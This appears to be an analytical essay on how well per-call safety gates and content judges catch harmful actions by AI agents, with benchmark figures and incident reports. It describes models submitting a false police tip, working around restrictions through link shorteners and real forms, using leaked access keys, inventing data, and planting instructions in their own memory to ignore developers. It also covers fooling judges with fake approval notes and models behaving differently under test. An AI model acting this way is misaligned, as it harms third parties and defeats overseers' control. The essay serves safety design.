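At 3,000 euros an hour, a fault that takes 110 minutes to notice and 10 minutes to fix costs 6,000 euros. An instant backup would save only 500 euros of that. An automatic check that runs every five minutes and restores the old settings when printing stops would limit the loss to 750 euros, so faster detection is the better remedy here.

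The gate also needs a measure of how much depends on the warehouse software. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording how critical an action is separately from whether someone can reverse it. With such a rating, the gate could refuse the change during working hours or require the automatic check first.

### Many small permitted steps

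Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to rank 400 job applications, and it moves every applicant with an employment gap down the list. Each move is a reversible, internal edit that the recruiter requested. But if many gaps come from years spent caring for children, the finished list may put most of the mothers near the bottom.

The harm appears only in the total, so the remedy is to check the whole batch, for example by comparing the share of women in the top 50 with their share of all applicants. The gate's record of past calls contains the ranking, but someone has to think of this comparison in advance. The comparison also requires data on applicants' gender, which the company may have good reasons not to record.

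Rare errors also add up over many calls. Let q be the share of proposed calls that are harmful, β the share of those that the gate misses, and H the number of calls. If the calls are independent, Ray gives the chance that at least one harmful call gets through as

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With the earlier illustrative figures of 5 harmful calls in 10,000 and a 17% miss rate, the chance of missing at least one harmful call is about 8% over 1,000 calls and 57% over 10,000. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the law professor Anat Lior calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a mistake in one of every 10,000, they make about 100 mistakes a day.

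Limiting the risk for a whole run requires a much stricter limit for each call. To keep the risk at 5% over 100 calls, Ray's calibration method allows a miss rate of only 0.05% for each harmful call. That requires at least 1,999 harmful examples, compared with 19 for a single call at 5%. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the 5% by 100, but it requires collecting entire runs that resemble real use.

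### Omissions

A gate acts only on calls that the agent proposes, so it can't prevent harm that comes from failing to make a call. If the assistant pays the March invoice but never tells the supplier, the supplier may suspend April's deliveries because it thinks the bill is unpaid.

A gate that must allow or block a payment immediately cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Ray uses this rule to prove that such gates are strictly weaker than *edit automata*, which are monitors that can hold back an action and insert it later. A gate that can also replace one call with another is still weaker than an edit automaton. Holding back the payment also fails if the confirmation must include a transaction number that exists only after the payment.

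A gate alone cannot enforce a deadline such as "confirm every payment within an hour". The rule is a safety property, but the last step of its bad prefix is the hour running out, which the gate cannot block. A timer outside the gate can alert a person or send a standard confirmation before the hour is up. Alternatively, the designer can change `transfer` so that it also notifies the payee.

These remedies cover only duties that somebody has written down. An assistant that reads a product-recall notice in the inbox and does nothing about it may not break any written rule, even if customers keep using the product.

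### A false tip to the police

An agent can also send a false statement through a tool it is allowed to use. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," named a street mentioned on the page, and submitted the form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

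Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms submitted on real websites among four categories of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. In one case, a model submitted a tip that went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in early October. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

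The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. If a gate had checked the call, the five proxies would probably have given these results:

| Proxy | Result for the false tip |
|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Fires under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, because the text reaches an outsider, but not under those of Zhai and colleagues, because a second message could correct it |
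| External side effect | Fires, because the police are outside Anthropic |
| Spending | Does not fire |
| Exfiltration | Does not fire, because the model invented the text |
| Scope violation | Does not fire if the gate checks only the list of prohibited actions, but might if a judge considers whether anyone wanted the submission |

An honest witness's tip, sent through the same form, would have triggered the same proxies, because none of them tests whether a statement is true. A gate that blocked every outside submission would have stopped the tip, but also much of the test, which was meant to take place on live websites.

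Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. If a list of permitted actions had included form submissions, the tip would still have gone through. Leaving them out would have stopped the tip but also blocked every harmless form.

A content judge given the page and the draft could have done better by detecting that the "description" referred to nothing on the page. A simpler rule would prohibit an agent from claiming to have witnessed an event, but whoever wrote the rule would have had to think of tip forms in advance.

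False content can also reach a user without any tool call. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that tried access keys people had left in public code repositories while it was looking for revenue data. One key worked but did not lead to the data. The model then invented figures and said they came from the requested website. A scope check might have stopped the use of the keys, but a program would have to compare the model's answer with the recorded tool results to catch the invented figures. That comparison would flag a number missing from the record but would accept a real number from the wrong year.

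### Code, memory and scheduled jobs

A call can be harmless when it runs and cause harm weeks later. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to set up a nightly job that deletes files older than 90 days from a folder of temporary files. The folder contains nothing worth keeping when the assistant creates the job. Later, a colleague starts storing contracts there, and the job deletes each one once it is more than 90 days old.

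Text that an agent stores for later can work the same way. Mediafax reports that another unreleased OpenAI model added instructions to its own working summaries, which a later instance of the model would read. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, including one with an instruction to ignore the developer's messages. The incident happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. OpenAI describes the behaviour as extremely rare. Saving a summary is a free, internal and reversible part of the agent's job, so the proxies would have given no reason to stop it.

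The best remedy is to check the later action as well as the one that prepares it. This works only if the later action passes through the same gate as the agent's own calls, and a job that the operating system starts at night usually doesn't. A company can route scheduled jobs through that gate and give each one an owner and an expiry date. It can also label each memory entry with its author, although the label "the agent" would not have revealed the problem in these summaries.

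### Harm that the user requests

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a colleague's home address, gym schedule and children's school, and to save them in a private file. The assistant reads only public pages. It spends nothing, tells no outsider and does what the employee wants, but the employee may be planning to stalk the colleague.

The exfiltration proxy does not fire, because each of these facts is public. The scope proxy makes matters worse by counting the user's request as authorisation. The colleague has no way to object, because neither the gate nor the assistant takes input from the people an action affects.

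A gate can apply prohibitions that the user cannot override, such as the hard denies in Claude Code's auto mode. In this case, it might limit searches about any one private person. But someone organising a surprise party could make several of the same searches. Telling harmful searches from harmless ones requires judging the user's motive, so whether the model itself refuses matters more here than for most other classes.

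### Harm from blocking

Blocking a call partway through a task can leave things worse than either not starting the task or finishing it. Suppose the assistant is moving the company's calendar to a new provider. It switches off the old calendar, and the gate then blocks the import because the new provider is not on the approved list. The company now has no calendar, although the two calls together would have been harmless.

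Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked call has no effect, but the harm here comes from an omission, the missing import, which the gate cannot repair. It is better to check all the steps before the first one runs, and to keep the old calendar on until the new one works. If the gate must stop a task halfway, the agent needs a prepared way to restore the old state or hand the work to a person.

Agents may also respond to a restriction by finding a more harmful route. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its own report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Search Engine Journal describes several examples. One research model lost access to the practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. Anthropic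 had also limited the length of web addresses, partly to block attacks, and other models used link-shortening services to get around the limit.

At OpenAI, agents building a spreadsheet together could not open each other's files because of a faulty configuration. According to Mediafax, they uploaded the workbook to a public service to share it with each other. A gate that checked for exfiltration might have caught the upload, but the agents would still have needed a permitted way to share the file. Telling a blocked agent which route it may use is therefore better than only refusing the action.

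### Coverage of the ATBench categories

A list compiled by other researchers is a useful check on these classes. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues published two benchmarks of synthetic agent runs. ATBench-Claw covers OpenClaw, an agent program that uses tools, add-on skills and messaging sessions. ATBench-Codex covers OpenAI's coding agent. Both label unsafe runs by what caused the danger, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

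Yang and colleagues did not compare their categories with the five proxies, so the matches in the next two tables are an interpretation. They assume a gate that labels who wrote each piece of text and keeps a record of past calls. The causes of danger come first:

| Risk source in ATBench | Proxy that could register it |
|---|---|
| Malicious user instruction | Not scope; another proxy only if the requested call triggers it |
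| Instruction hidden in the user's own prompt | Usually none, because pasted text carries the user's label |
| Unclear sender or session | Scope, if the gate verifies the sender |
| Instruction planted in outside content, a code repository or a tool description | Scope |
| Contaminated memory or session state | Scope, if the label stays with the stored text |
| Unreliable information; corrupted tool output | None |
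| Malicious tool; compromised skill or plugin; compromised dependency or tool server | External side effects or exfiltration, but only if the gate can observe what the tool does |
| Exploited software vulnerability | Scope, if the agent runs the exploit; otherwise often none |
| Failure of the agent or model itself | Depends on the resulting call |
| Misunderstood order of priority among policies | Scope, if the gate applies the policies itself |

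The proxies fit the ways an agent can fail better than the causes, because both concern what the agent does:

| Failure mode in ATBench | Proxy that could register it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed or over-privileged action; bypassed approval; action beyond the intended scope | Scope | Cases where the gate misreads a vague request |
| Destructive change to a workspace | Irreversibility, scope | Damage before the undo |
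| Unsafe shell command or script | Irreversibility, external side effects | Effects the gate cannot predict |
| Improper tool use | Scope, spending | A wrong choice within the limits |
| Insecure interaction or execution | External side effects | A dangerous file already inside the boundary |
| Harmful chain of harmless calls | Exfiltration | Chains that do not leak data |
| Message to the wrong recipient or channel | Scope, external side effects, exfiltration | A wrong colleague, if the user named nobody |
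| Wasteful execution | Spending | Other people's time |
| Departure from a procedure, or inaction | Scope, for a step out of order | Inaction |
| Unsafe unattended automation | Spending, for repeated charges | Jobs that run outside the gate |
| Flawed planning or reasoning | None | A bad plan made of acceptable calls |
| Unauthorised disclosure | Exfiltration | Inferred secrets |
| False or unverified information; offensive content; instructions for harmful acts; malicious programs | None | All of it, unless a later call triggers a proxy |

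Between them, the proxies partly cover 12 of the 13 behavioural failures but only one of the five failures in what the agent writes. Yang and colleagues similarly leave one kind of false statement, an agent's unsupported claim of success, off their list of sensitive actions, though they use it as a label for diagnosing runs.

These counts depend on how the researchers divided the categories and do not measure how often each failure happens. A partial match can also miss serious harms, as it does with inaction. The benchmarks' separate list of harms includes unfair allocation, emotional distress and the waste of public services, none of which any proxy measures.

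### Adding history and judges to the gate

One response to these gaps is to give the gate more information. A longer history is the easiest to add, because a program can compute totals and check the order of steps without interpreting text. It helps with harms that build up over many small steps and with those that depend on where stored text came from. To catch false statements and harmful requests, the gate needs a judge that reads content.

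Yang and colleagues tested 11 judges on whether each complete run was safe. The table shows how many unsafe runs three of them caught. It also shows how many safe runs they wrongly flagged, which follows from the published accuracy, recall and F1 scores:

| Judge | OpenClaw: unsafe runs caught | OpenClaw: safe runs flagged | Codex: unsafe runs caught | Codex: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
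| Llama-Guard-4-12B, a safety classifier | 60% | 5% | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a general model | 88% | 22% | 79% | 26% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, the researchers' own judge | 93% | 21% | 92% | 28% |

The best judge missed few unsafe runs, but it would have stopped more than a quarter of the safe coding runs. It also had the advantage of seeing the finished run, whereas a gate has to act before the harmful call. Its makers built the benchmark too, so it might do less well on other data.

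The judges had particular difficulty where the proxies are also weak. On ATBench-Claw, the cases that remained hard for the strongest judges were mostly dangers from users or prompts, along with some disclosures and misleading information. On ATBench-Codex, misleading or unverified output was among the categories with the largest gaps between judges.

A content judge can also be deceived by the text it reads, as Ray shows. Ray took 35 descriptions of attackers' goals and added a 16-token note saying that an administrator had already approved the request. With the decision threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η on each call, Ray's bound on the chance of a harmful run rises from δ to

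min(1, δ + Hη).

At an increase of 20 points, the bound reaches 1 after five calls and guarantees nothing.

Auto mode removes tool outputs from its classifier's input to protect it from text that attackers may have written. But a judge that checks facts has to read those outputs, which exposes it to that text. Without the police page, for example, a judge could not have noticed that the page described no suspect.

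Judges work better on narrow questions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that when Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the cases in the October report, they stopped every one. Those cases had prompted the new tools, so the result is little evidence of how well they would stop other kinds of misbehaviour. Ending a task also does less harm in a test than in an office, where the agent may have just switched off the calendar and would leave it off.

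### Relying on other safeguards

The alternative is to treat the proxies as limits on damage and use other safeguards for the harms they miss. Isolation is the most reliable of these where it is possible. After discovering the false tip and the other incidents in its October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents another false tip from the same kind of test. Anthropic says its earlier cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in at least one case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an environment connected to the internet. An office assistant has to send email, so it cannot be kept offline.

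Better training addresses harms that no gate can recognise, such as an omission or a malicious request phrased as ordinary work. It can also change how an agent reacts to a block, and Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. Mediafax reports some evidence that such behaviour can become rarer. During training, 2.15% of the monitored summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't show what caused the drop.

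Developers cannot test a model in every situation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, so they rely on test results, which are also proxies. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested were more likely to respect warnings in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests help compare models even if they do not give reliable rates of harm.

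Monitoring after the event can find what the gate and the training missed, but it may be slow. Anthropic discovered the police tip 72 days after the model submitted it. The tip was already marked as spam in police records, but officials did not explain why, so the next false report might not be.

For an office assistant, the two responses work best on different calls. A judge that wrongly flags 28% of what it reads would raise about 2,800 false alarms on 10,000 routine calls, which is too many to tolerate. If it read only the five forms that the assistant submits to outsiders each week, it would raise one or two. Five forms are also few enough for a person to check, and that person could ask where each factual claim came from. For routine calls, limits on damage and a well-trained model are more practical, although they leave some false statements and omissions for people to find later.
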